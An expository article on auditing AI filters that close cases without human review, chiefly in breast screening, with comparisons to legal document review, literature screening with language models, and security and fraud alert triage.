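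According to figures collected by Hovda and colleagues, 95 Norwegian radiologists read 247,122 exams twice in 2024, an average of 5,203 readings each. A 60% cut would lower that average to 2,081.

| Minimum | Readings per year | Needed before the cut | Average Norwegian radiologist after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 480 | 1,200 | Meets it |
| Australia | 2,000 | 5,000 | Barely meets it |
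| European guideline, lower limit | 3,500 | 8,750 | Falls short |
| England | 5,000 | 12,500 | Falls short |

The European guideline also has an upper limit of 11,000 readings a year, according to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences*. To keep 5,000 readings after the cut, a reader would have had to exceed that limit beforehand. English readers would fare little better than Norwegian ones. The median radiologist in the English study read about 5,500 screening mammograms a year, which would fall to 2,200. English rules let readers count up to 1,000 mammograms from women with symptoms, but most would still be well short of 5,000.

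Someone who reads fewer than 5,000 mammograms a year is not necessarily a poor reader. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*, Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues note that the 5,000 figure rests only on expert opinion. Their own Norwegian study found the best results between 4,000 and 10,000 readings a year.

The number of readings is also a poor measure of practice when AI filters exams first. The average Norwegian radiologist reads about 33 exams a year in which screening finds a cancer, and would still read about 32 with the filter. Nearly all of the 3,100 exams it removes are normal. A programme could therefore set one minimum number of readings for the remaining queue and another for ordinary normal exams.

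A minimum volume also lets a programme judge a reader's results. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that an American reader needs to read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year for a programme to be 95% confident that the reader performs adequately. Most cancers remain in a filtered queue, so the programme loses less information about detection than the drop in volume suggests. But the benchmarks for recall and detection come from unfiltered screening, so the programme would have to recalculate them for a filtered queue.

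### Switching the AI off

A programme could keep everyone above the minimum by giving the work to fewer readers. After a 60% cut, Norway would have about 198,000 readings a year, enough for 39 radiologists at 5,000 each. But if a fault or a failed audit forced the programme to stop filtering for a long time, those 39 would each have about 12,700 readings a year, more than the European limit.

Under the European range of 3,500 to 11,000 exams a year per reader, Norway would need between 45 and 56 readers. With 50, each would read about 4,000 exams a year with the filter and 9,900 without it. This assumes they share the work evenly and can read images from other centres. The smallest Norwegian centre screened 5,635 women in 2024, so with the filter, no reader there could reach 3,500 on local exams alone.

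Having enough staff does not guarantee that they can still read a full list well. The last phase of the Norwegian colonoscopy trial comes closest to testing this, and its result is reassuring for doctors who had used AI for only a few months. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that practising a task less once a tool does it reliably is not inherently harmful, but becomes dangerous when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs if the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend planned periods of work with the AI disabled and separate audits of performance with and without it.

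For a filtered queue, such a period would mean reading complete, unfiltered batches. Readers would practise on the ordinary mix of exams, in which cancers are as rare as they would be if the filter failed. Reading an unfiltered batch every 20th working day would use about 5% of the reading time that the filter saves.

### Trainees who start behind a filter

Experienced readers have already seen tens of thousands of normal exams, but a trainee who starts on AI-filtered exams may see few ordinary ones. Rosenberg notes in a *Radiology* editorial that American rules require initial experience of only 240 mammograms within six months. A trainee could meet this requirement from a filtered queue without seeing any of the ordinary normal exams that make up most of screening.

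The colonoscopy evidence on trainees is mildly encouraging. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations while using AI, up from 31.9% before. Once they stopped using it, their adjusted results were close to their starting level, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later independent work, but it studied only six endoscopists.

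Both studies tested AI help during an examination, and the trainees still saw normal cases. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps, and they recommend sessions without AI. Trainees whose cases have been pre-filtered by AI also need to see normal cases.

### Bringing normal exams back

Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists mixed lists and a random share of normal exams, both to relieve fatigue and to preserve their sense of what is normal. For trainees, they propose teaching lists of selected normal exams, or second reports on exams that the AI has cleared. They do not report testing any of these remedies.

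The table shows how much reading time the random share would take in Norway if the filter closes 60% of exams and a closed exam takes 39 seconds to read, the mean for exams tagged "normal" in the German PRAIM study. Under these assumptions, the filter saves the 95 radiologists about 3,200 hours of reading a year in total.

| Goal | Closed exams returned to each radiologist per year | Hours per radiologist | Total hours | Share of saved time used |
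|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader sees 5% of closed exams | 78 | 0.8 | 80 | 2.5% |
| Everyone reaches 3,500 readings | 1,419 | 15 | 1,460 | 45% |
| Everyone reaches 5,000 readings | 2,919 | 32 | 3,004 | 94% |

Meeting the 5,000 minimum this way would undo almost all of the filter's benefit. A 5% share adds little work and can also be used to check the filter, but it gives each radiologist only 78 exams in place of about 3,100. Nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain a sense of what is normal. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to start with a small share for everyone and give more to trainees and readers with low volumes.

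Trainees' second reports take little of the senior staff's time. A trainee who spent a minute on each of 1,000 cleared exams would need about 17 hours. But trainees who know that the AI has cleared every exam may learn to just agree with it. Supervisors can avoid this by hiding the AI's result and mixing in exams from the remaining queue, including some with known cancers. An experienced reader must also settle disagreements, because an exam the AI cleared may still be abnormal.

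Teaching lists may teach more per exam, because supervisors can choose normal exams that people often mistake for disease and give the answer straight away. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* cites American and Australian research that links regular feedback to better specificity. Readers get no such feedback on the returned exams in a working list unless someone follows the women up.

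Regular test sets can show whether a reader's specificity is falling. They should include some exams that the filter would have closed, since readers no longer practise on those. Readers judge differently in a test than in the clinic, so the results are better for tracking a reader over time than for predicting performance with real patients.

A second measure is the recall rate among the returned exams. In PRAIM, about 1.2% of the exams tagged "normal" led to a recall. If this rate rose while the filter and its threshold stayed the same, readers might be losing their sense of what is normal. A radiologist with 78 returned exams a year would recall about one woman, so a programme would have to pool results from all its readers to see a trend.

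## Measuring errors among cases nobody reviewed

A programme that returns some closed exams to its radiologists for practice can also use them to check the filter for misses that might otherwise stay hidden for years.

### How unchecked cases inflate sensitivity

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of verification bias. Five hundred people have a scan for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to the 100 whose scans look abnormal, and 75 agree. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy.

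| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, and the five missed cancers all came from that tenth. Scaling the results for normal and abnormal scans up to everyone in each group gives 67 of 117 cancers caught, a sensitivity of 57%. The same adjustment raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

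This scaling is the Begg–Greenes correction, named after its inventors. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of people with positive and negative tests, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the share with cancer among those whom doctors checked in each group. Then

*corrected sensitivity* = *n*₁*q*₁ / (*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂)

The correction assumes that, within each group, unchecked people have cancer as often as checked ones. If most people who have a biopsy after a normal scan do so because they have felt a lump, *q*₂ will be too high and the corrected sensitivity too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends checking a random share of the people who test negative. In the paper's own prostate screening data, 221 men had negative results on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because separate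 software had flagged his scan. The basic formula would apply his result to the other 220.

Even when the cases to check are chosen at random, the correction is unstable if there are few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

When a filter closes exams outright, nobody checks them, so *q*₂ is zero divided by zero and the correction is impossible.

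Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections fail when experts always decide certain cases the same way, because those cases are almost never checked. It proposes learning from the experts' decisions in such cases. This method can't be used to judge a filter, because it would mean assuming that closed exams are healthy.

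*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may support only a range of possible values if the people who choose which cases to check know something that the records don't contain. A single estimate requires that checking be effectively random among cases with the same recorded details, and that every kind of case have some chance of being checked. A random audit meets both conditions by design.

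The missing cases also matter if a developer retrains the filter on its own results. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of case, and all the cases it accepts turn out to be positive. Retraining on them pushes the model to its most extreme permitted setting, because the data contain no counterexamples.

### Where the truth can come from

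The table lists five sources of evidence on a filter's misses, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison of interval cancers | Later cancers under the whole workflow | Small losses, and the filter's separate effect |
| Paired reading of every exam | Closed cancers that ordinary readers catch | Cancers that readers also miss |
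| Registry linkage after two years | Diagnosed cancers among women with closed exams | Whether a reader could have seen them |
| Random audit of closed exams | Cancers that auditors catch in a sample | Cancers that auditors miss, and very rare errors |
| Retrospective simulation | Cancers below the threshold in old records | Changes in reviewers' behaviour |

#### Randomised comparisons

Randomised trials are the fairest test of whether a workflow leaves more cancers to surface later, but they measure a filter's errors imprecisely. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues could rule out only increases in interval cancers above 18%, or about 0.3 per 1,000 women. In the German PRAIM study, the exams tagged "normal" contained only 0.08 detected cancers per 1,000 women screened. A trial of 106,000 women could therefore easily fail to detect the effect of a filter that missed several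 times as many. Any extra cancers that readers find with the AI's help can also offset the filter's misses in the interval-cancer count, and a slow-growing cancer in an unreviewed exam may not surface until the next screen.

Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, complicates comparisons of sensitivity. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of MASAI's extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, but it is weak evidence because many harmless cancers would also be small and confined to the breast. Interval cancers are a better measure in this respect because they are usually found through symptoms.

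#### Paired reading

A programme that uses a paired design, such as the Spanish AITIC trial's, can count the cancers that readers catch in exams the filter would have closed. Some of those cancers may be harmless, in which case the count would overstate the harm of missing them.

The readers must not know the AI's result. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues let radiologists in the AI group see the "normal" tag, which may have led them to overlook nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found in tagged exams. If so, a count of the filter's errors based on their readings would have missed those cancers too.

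#### Registry linkage

A cancer registry can reveal tumours that both the AI and the readers missed, but the measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. In the British simulation, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the two original readers' sensitivity before arbitration was by definition 100% for the 352 cancers found at screening. Adding 136 interval cancers and 235 cancers from the next screening round lowered it to 56%.

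Published studies differ in which cancers they count and how long they follow patients. Of six studies in the review by Zeng and colleagues, two counted only cancers found at screening. The other four also counted interval cancers, one with 12 months of follow-up and three with 24. Because of these differences, the six studies' sensitivities are not directly comparable.

The records may also be incomplete. The British researchers found fewer interval cancers in local databases than in the national system and had to add known cases to make up the difference. Kelly and colleagues did the same. A programme that relied on its local database would have overestimated its sensitivity.

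Many interval cancers were not visible at screening, so counting them all as errors is too harsh. Estimates of the share that readers could have caught vary widely:

- *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* classes 13% of the interval cancers in a British group as missed, and gives a figure of about 20% for the national programme.
- Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found visible signs in 31% of 119 Swiss cases.
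- *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* gives 17% for clear misses and 39% if subtler but significant signs also count.

All of these cancers came from exams that radiologists had read and cleared. No radiologist has read the exams the filter closed, so the cancers in them could include obvious ones. A programme therefore shouldn't use these percentages to excuse most of its filter's misses. It should have radiologists review the old images, mixed with images from healthy women, without telling them which women developed cancer.

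#### Retrospective simulation

Simulation takes few resources and gives a first estimate before launch, but it may count the AI as correct when it was right only by accident. In the British simulation, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the correct spot in only 16%. A filter would have kept all the flagged exams for human reading, but a reader drawn to the wrong spot might still have missed the tumour.

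### An audit step by step

A random audit can start on the first day and gives results within weeks.

1. Define a miss. An audit reading can find cancers that a radiologist would have caught. Only follow-up can find the rest.
2. Set a limit on misses per 10,000 closed exams, and fix the sample size before looking at any results.
3. Let software draw the sample at random from all closed exams, and record each exam's chance of selection. Cover every site, X-ray machine and software version.
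4. Mix the sampled exams into the ordinary worklist, and hide both their AI scores and the reason they are there.
5. Apply the usual rules for second readings, consensus and recall, so that further tests settle each suspicion while treatment can still help the woman.
6. Calculate the miss rate and its upper bound.
7. Follow rules agreed in advance when a miss turns up. One miss may call for a search for the cause, while several may call for a lower threshold or a pause in filtering.
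8. After two years, check all closed exams against the registry, including those that auditors cleared. Auditors' misses bias the audit just as unread exams bias the original figures.

#### How many exams to read

Suppose the filter's true miss rate is *p*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen exams contain no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for a small *p* is

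*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If auditors read 3,000 closed exams and find no misses, the programme can rule out a miss rate above one per 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one per 10,000 takes about 30,000 exams.

One reader taking 39 seconds per exam would need 325 hours to audit 30,000 exams. That is 29% of the 1,112 reading hours that the filter in the staffing example saved in a year by closing 51,300 exams. Follow-up tests would add roughly 370 hours of work. About 1.2% of tagged exams in PRAIM led to a recall, which implies that the audit would recall about 370 women and find about four cancers. Most of these women would face a false alarm from a check that mainly benefits others, and the programme should weigh that harm when it sets the sample size.

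Checking 5% of closed exams, as in the staffing example, means reading about 2,570 exams a year. Reaching 30,000 would take nearly 12 years at that rate. The count should restart whenever the software or threshold changes in a way that could affect accuracy. Several programmes using the same version could pool their audits, but they should still examine each site's results separately.

The smaller audit can still detect a serious fault. At PRAIM's rate of 0.13 detected cancers per 1,000 tagged exams, auditors would have a 72% chance of finding no misses in a year. If a fault raised the rate tenfold, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, but they could easily overlook a doubling of the rate.

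An audit plan that allows no misses will also fail many good filters. If the limit is one miss per 10,000 exams and a filter's true rate is half that, a sample of 30,000 exams has only a 22% chance of containing no misses. The upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n* after one miss and 6.3/*n* after two, so allowing two misses requires about 63,000 exams to support the same limit. These formulas don't hold if auditors keep reading exams until the bound looks low enough.

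#### Reading more exams near the threshold

Cancers in closed exams tend to have scores near the threshold. An audit can read more of those exams, then use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. If exam *i* had a probability *π*ᵢ of selection, it receives a weight of 1/*π*ᵢ. With *N* closed exams, the estimated false omission rate is

*F* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ)

The sum covers the sampled exams, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For a fixed number of readings, the estimate is most precise when the number sampled from each score band is proportional to the square root of the product of the band's number of exams and its expected number of misses.

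The example below applies the rule to the Norwegian data for a programme that screens 100,000 women, closes 70% of exams and has time for 10,000 audit readings. Expected misses include only cancers that radiologists had caught.

| Score band | Closed exams | Expected misses | Exams to read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 50,000 | 2.4 | 4,600 | 10.9 |
| Next 20% | 20,000 | 8.2 | 5,400 | 3.7 |

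Suppose auditors find two misses, both in the upper band. The estimated total is 2 × 3.7 = 7.4 misses, or 1.1 per 10,000 closed exams. Without weights, the estimate would be two per 10,000, almost twice as high.

An evenly spread sample would need about 13,200 readings for the same precision, so the uneven sample saves about a quarter of those readings. The saving depends on how strongly misses cluster near the threshold. In the American data from Bernstein and colleagues, where the cancers were spread more evenly over the closed exams, the same method would save only about 11%.

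Uneven sampling also raises the upper bound on missed cancers when auditors find none. Without assumptions about where the misses are, the bound is three times the largest weight, which is 33 cancers in this example, compared with 21 for an even sample of 10,000. If a software fault gave low scores to obvious cancers, auditors would be least likely to detect it in the band where they read the smallest share of exams. A programme can take an even sample to set the bound and add exams near the threshold to help decide where the threshold should be.

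#### Auditors who see almost only normal exams

Both formulas assume auditors recognise every miss, but people overlook targets they rarely see. About one in 7,700 of PRAIM's tagged exams had a detected cancer. At that rate, a Norwegian radiologist who checked 78 closed exams a year would see a cancer about once a century.

Mixing closed exams into the remaining queue gives auditors more cancers to find and makes it harder to guess which exams the AI cleared. The programme can also insert known cancers to measure the auditors' sensitivity, *s*. If auditors find no misses in *n* closed exams, the upper bound on the miss rate becomes 3/(*sn*). With a sensitivity of 80%, ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 exams instead of 30,000. The inserted cancers should have low AI scores, like the closed exams, because auditors may find typical cancers much more easily.

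### Sampling the discarded pile in legal cases

Lawyers face a similar problem when a lawsuit requires them to hand over the relevant documents from a huge collection. In technology-assisted review, software ranks or classifies the documents, and people may never read those it predicts are irrelevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which is the same as the false omission rate.

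People may disagree about whether to sample the unreviewed cases. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the plaintiffs proposed a random sample of the "null set", the documents that the search had left out. The defendants instead proposed further talks if the other side reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The defendants' proposal would leave it to people who couldn't see the excluded documents to identify what was missing, much as a screening programme would if it waited for patients to report the filter's mistakes.

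Early legal reviews often used a sample of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that such samples give only a coarse estimate of overall sensitivity. Suppose a review finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards a million others, and 24 of the 2,399 documents sampled from the discards are relevant. The estimate is then that about 10,000 relevant documents were discarded, but the true number could be anywhere from 6,400 to 14,900, so the review's sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 61%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that these samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that a review succeeded.

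They also insist on blind checks, and cite Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answer. The search order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, shows how to arrange one. As ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* describes it, the protocol mixes three groups of documents:

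- 500 that reviewers marked as relevant
- 500 that reviewers marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that nobody reviewed because the software had excluded them

An expert on the case then judges all 3,000 documents blind. This checks the human reviewers as well as the software. It should also keep relevant documents common enough to hold the expert's attention, since about a sixth of the set comes from the pile marked relevant. A screening audit could copy this design, though legal relevance is a matter of judgement on which experts often disagree, whereas a biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious spot is cancer.

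### Literature screening with language models

Researchers who review literature also discard most records after a quick look, and some now use large language models for this step. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared two human workflows with seven model runs on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. The two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 42% to 45% of the records and found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that proved eligible.

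Figalová and colleagues call these estimates "operational" because nobody knows how many eligible studies there were in total. The review team never sought the full text of 209 records and couldn't obtain it for another 63. Before the comparison began, one person had also removed 4,160 records based on their titles alone. If just 1% of those were eligible, a workflow that found 83% of the known eligible studies would have found only about 73% of all the eligible studies in the original search. The team could have tested this with little work by checking 300 of the removed records at random. If none were eligible, the upper bound on the share of eligible records among those removed would have been about 1%.

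Two runs of the language model GPT-5.4 with the same setup disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. An audit should therefore sample the records discarded by the run being audited, since a repeat run could discard different studies even if its overall accuracy were similar.

### Figures to publish

A programme should report the filter's errors, the reviewers' errors and the combined result separately. The example uses data from Bernstein and colleagues, with all exams scoring 0.05 or lower closed and the old readings unchanged.

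| Figure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme sensitivity | 686 of 864 cancers | 79.4% | 76.6–82.0% |
| False omission rate | 49 of 41,127 closed exams | 1.2 per 1,000 | 0.9–1.6 |
| Readers' sensitivity, remaining queue | 686 of 815 cancers | 84.2% | 81.5–86.5% |
| Readers' specificity, remaining queue | 65,555 of 72,287 healthy exams | 90.7% | 90.5–90.9% |

Programme sensitivity is the share of cancers that the filter passes on (815 of 864, or 94.3%) multiplied by the readers' sensitivity on those cancers. Grossman and Cormack criticise legal software vendors for reporting only the share of relevant documents that the software keeps. In their example, a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the ones it keeps, so the whole process finds only 42%.

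An audit can give a provisional false omission rate within months, but programme sensitivity can't be calculated until registry data are available. The audit rate covers only cancers that auditors can see, while the rate in the table also includes cancers that radiologists had missed, so a programme should label the two versions. It should report each figure with the length of follow-up, the software version and the threshold. For an audit result, it should also give the number of exams read, how they were selected and the auditors' measured sensitivity.

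## Running filtered queues for fraud and security alerts

Banks and security teams have no equivalent of the cancer registry that a breast screening programme can eventually use to check its closed exams. If a filter closes an alert about a real fraud or intrusion, they may find out months later or never. Criminals can also change their behaviour to get past the filter. Many teams had too few people to review every alert even before they installed one.

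### The path of an alert

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Its reviewers are known as analysts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, and Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe much the same path:

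1. Detection tools compare activity with a set of rules and raise an alert when something matches, such as a login from an unfamiliar place.
2. Software removes duplicates and merges alerts that seem to belong to the same attack.
3. A machine-learning model scores the rest, and the centre may close those with the lowest scores automatically.
4. A first-line analyst gathers evidence on each remaining alert, then closes it or escalates it.
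5. Senior analysts investigate the escalated alerts and advise on how to contain the damage.

Most of the time in step 4 goes to collecting evidence, and only a small part to judging the alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a university use one system to look up a suspicious address, another to find the computer that contacted it, and a third to identify the computer's owner.

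Bank fraud teams often use a model to choose which cases analysts review. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the model scores a batch of cases and flags the highest-scoring share. Software assigns these to analysts at random, and the bank automatically accepts the rest. In anti-money-laundering teams, rules or models flag transactions, and analysts decide which ones to report to the authorities.

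### What causes alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and accuracy in people who receive more alerts than they can properly judge. Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of it: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A centre has a problem when any of these exceeds the limit it has set.

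Volume is the most obvious cause. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that a real centre collected over four years in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024). According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, or about two to 13 alerts a day.

False alarms are a second cause, but analysts use the term to mean different things. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One interviewee said that 99% of alerts were false positives.

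The interviews showed that most of these alerts were what one analyst called "benign triggers". The rule had matched what it was written to match, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold folding tables, and every sale set off a database attack alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. In Yang and colleagues' data, 49% of alerts had a legitimate explanation of this kind and another 27% were failed attacks.

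Someone can correct a badly written rule that raises false alarms. Benign triggers, where a rule correctly detects activity that turns out to be harmless, are harder to filter because recognising them takes knowledge of the organisation, and an attacker could do the same thing for a bad reason.

The third cause is that analysts can't judge some alerts from what they see. Interviewees complained of products that gave a one-sentence description and hid the reason for the alert. Other alerts lacked context. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. A filter that closes easy alerts leaves these in the queue, so they will probably make up a larger share of it.

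The study by Alahmadi and colleagues is earlier and mostly covers British security firms whose managers agreed to take part. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools.

### Results from live security centres

Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey came from working centres. Turcotte and colleagues provide one of the more detailed live results, from testing their system AACT on alerts from Sophos customers. Sophos sells security monitoring and employs two of the three researchers.

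AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, based mainly on how analysts recently handled alerts of the same type and alerts about the same user or device. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. From a sample of closed alerts that analysts reviewed, Turcotte and colleagues estimated that the system had closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation.

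The counts in their six-month training data show what happened to the queue.

| | All alerts | Remaining queue |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,202,868 | 474,034 |
| Investigated | 161,886 | 161,886 |
| Share investigated | 13% | 34% |

Analysts therefore opened an investigation for about one alert in three, compared with the one in seven it would have been without the filter. The remaining alerts were also harder for software to sort. At a miss rate of about 1.5%, a new model trained on them could close only another 34%.

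If 13% of the 3.1 million alerts also deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of them. Yet Turcotte and colleagues know of only two incidents that it missed completely. An intrusion often sets off several alerts, and in the other cases at least one reached an analyst. A woman whose screening exam is wrongly cleared isn't checked again until the next round, so a miss rate per alert can't be compared directly with one per woman. The count of two may also be too low, because it includes only the misses that came to light.

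Banstola and colleagues tested a language model that gathers evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. Experienced analysts used it on 108 live tickets. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of the tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The three analysts who used it most saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but that estimate relies on their memory of how long tickets used to take, and they chose which tickets to give it.

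Many of the disagreements arose because the model lacked local knowledge. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service for creating private connections, which students at the university often use.

#### Language models in staged attacks

In staged attacks, researchers know which alerts are true, so they can count the ones a system misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) recommends reading the share of attack alerts that a system dismisses together with the share of all alerts it sends to analysts. A system that dismissed every alert would leave analysts no work but miss every attack.

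A filtering model can do worse than chance. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model that chose a quarter of the alert groups for review. It kept 6.0% of the groups linked to an attack, while a random choice would have kept about 25%. Ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4%. A centre should therefore compare any filter with this simple ranking before buying it.

### Ten thousand alerts a day

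Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are true. That share, one in 500, is still about 20 times the share at Yang and colleagues' centre. The filter performs like AACT, closing 61% of all alerts and 1.36% of the true ones. Analysts need three minutes for an alert that the filter would close and ten for any other. These times are assumptions, but both fall within the 1-to-16-minute range that covers 90% of triage times at Sophos.

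| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the queue | 10,000 | 3,900 |
| True alerts in the queue | 20 | 19.7 |
| Alerts per true alert | 500 | 198 |
| Hours of work | 955 | 650 |
| Analysts needed, at six hours each | 159 | 108 |
| Share that 50 analysts can review | 31% | 46% |
| True alerts that 50 analysts review | 6.3 | 9.1 |

The filter closes 61% of the alerts but removes only 32% of the work. Just 0.5% of the remaining alerts are true, which is still rare enough that analysts are prone to miss them.

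The last two rows assume that the centre has only 50 analysts, who take alerts in random order. Before filtering, they never look at 14 of the 20 true alerts. In screening, radiologists used to read every exam, so each cancer in an exam that the filter closes is one they might have found. But in an understaffed centre, a filter increases the number of true alerts that analysts see as long as it closes a smaller share of the true alerts than of the work. In this example, it could close almost a third of the true alerts without reducing the number that analysts see.

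That standard is too low. As in screening, analysts can use the model to review the highest-scoring alerts first, without closing any. A filter that always closes the same kind of alert also gives attackers a reliable way to avoid review, which leaving alerts unreviewed at random does not.

The example also shows why benchmark results can mislead. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a language-model agent caught 97.1% of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alerts, so 84% of the cases it flagged were real. At the same rates, in a queue with 20 true alerts among 10,000, the agent would flag about 2,680 cases, of which 0.7% would be real. The difference arises because real incidents made up a much larger share of the benchmark than of a working queue.

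### Fraud alerts and limited staff

Few banks publish how many of their alerts are false. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) repeats a figure of more than 95% for rule-based systems and contrasts it with less than 3% for a machine-learning system. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the second could be the share of legitimate transactions flagged rather than the share of alerts that are false. If one transaction in 1,000 is criminal, a system that flags every criminal transaction and 3% of the legitimate ones raises about 30 false alerts for each true one, so about 97% of its alerts are false.

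Rules look better in one live result. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. In its first month with a team of three analysts, 89% of its alerts proved justified, compared with 61% under the old rules. But the 89% figure doesn't show how many mules the system missed, and a system can score highly by flagging only the obvious cases.

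*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

Without a usable filter, an understaffed team may end up choosing cases arbitrarily. In one scenario from *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), simple rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. At the paper's assumed 20 minutes per alert and six working hours a day per analyst, reviewing them all would take nearly 30,000 analysts.

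#### Which analyst gets which case

Once a filter has chosen the cases, a team must divide them among analysts who differ in skill and can each handle only so many. Alves and colleagues built FiFAR to test methods for assigning cases. It contains a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst can take a limited number of cases from every batch, because a team can't use next week's spare hours to clear today's queue.

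The researchers counted one missed fraud as equal to about 19 wrongly declined customers. They compared a model alone with three ways of involving people. In all three, the model declined the highest-scoring 5% of applications and accepted the lowest-scoring ones.

| Who decides the cases in between | Total cost, in missed frauds |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
| Analysts, assigned at random | 746–768 |
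| Analysts, assigned one case at a time by predicted errors | 773–790 |
| Analysts, assigned by optimising the whole batch | 765–789 |

The ranges cover 16 staffing scenarios with a mixed team, and random assignment had the lowest cost in all of them. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them. When the simulated analysts had simpler habits, optimising assignments across the whole batch worked better than random assignment.

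A later method did improve on such baselines. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trained one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to predict each analyst's errors, then used a solver to assign the whole batch of cases within everyone's workload limits. The method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts.

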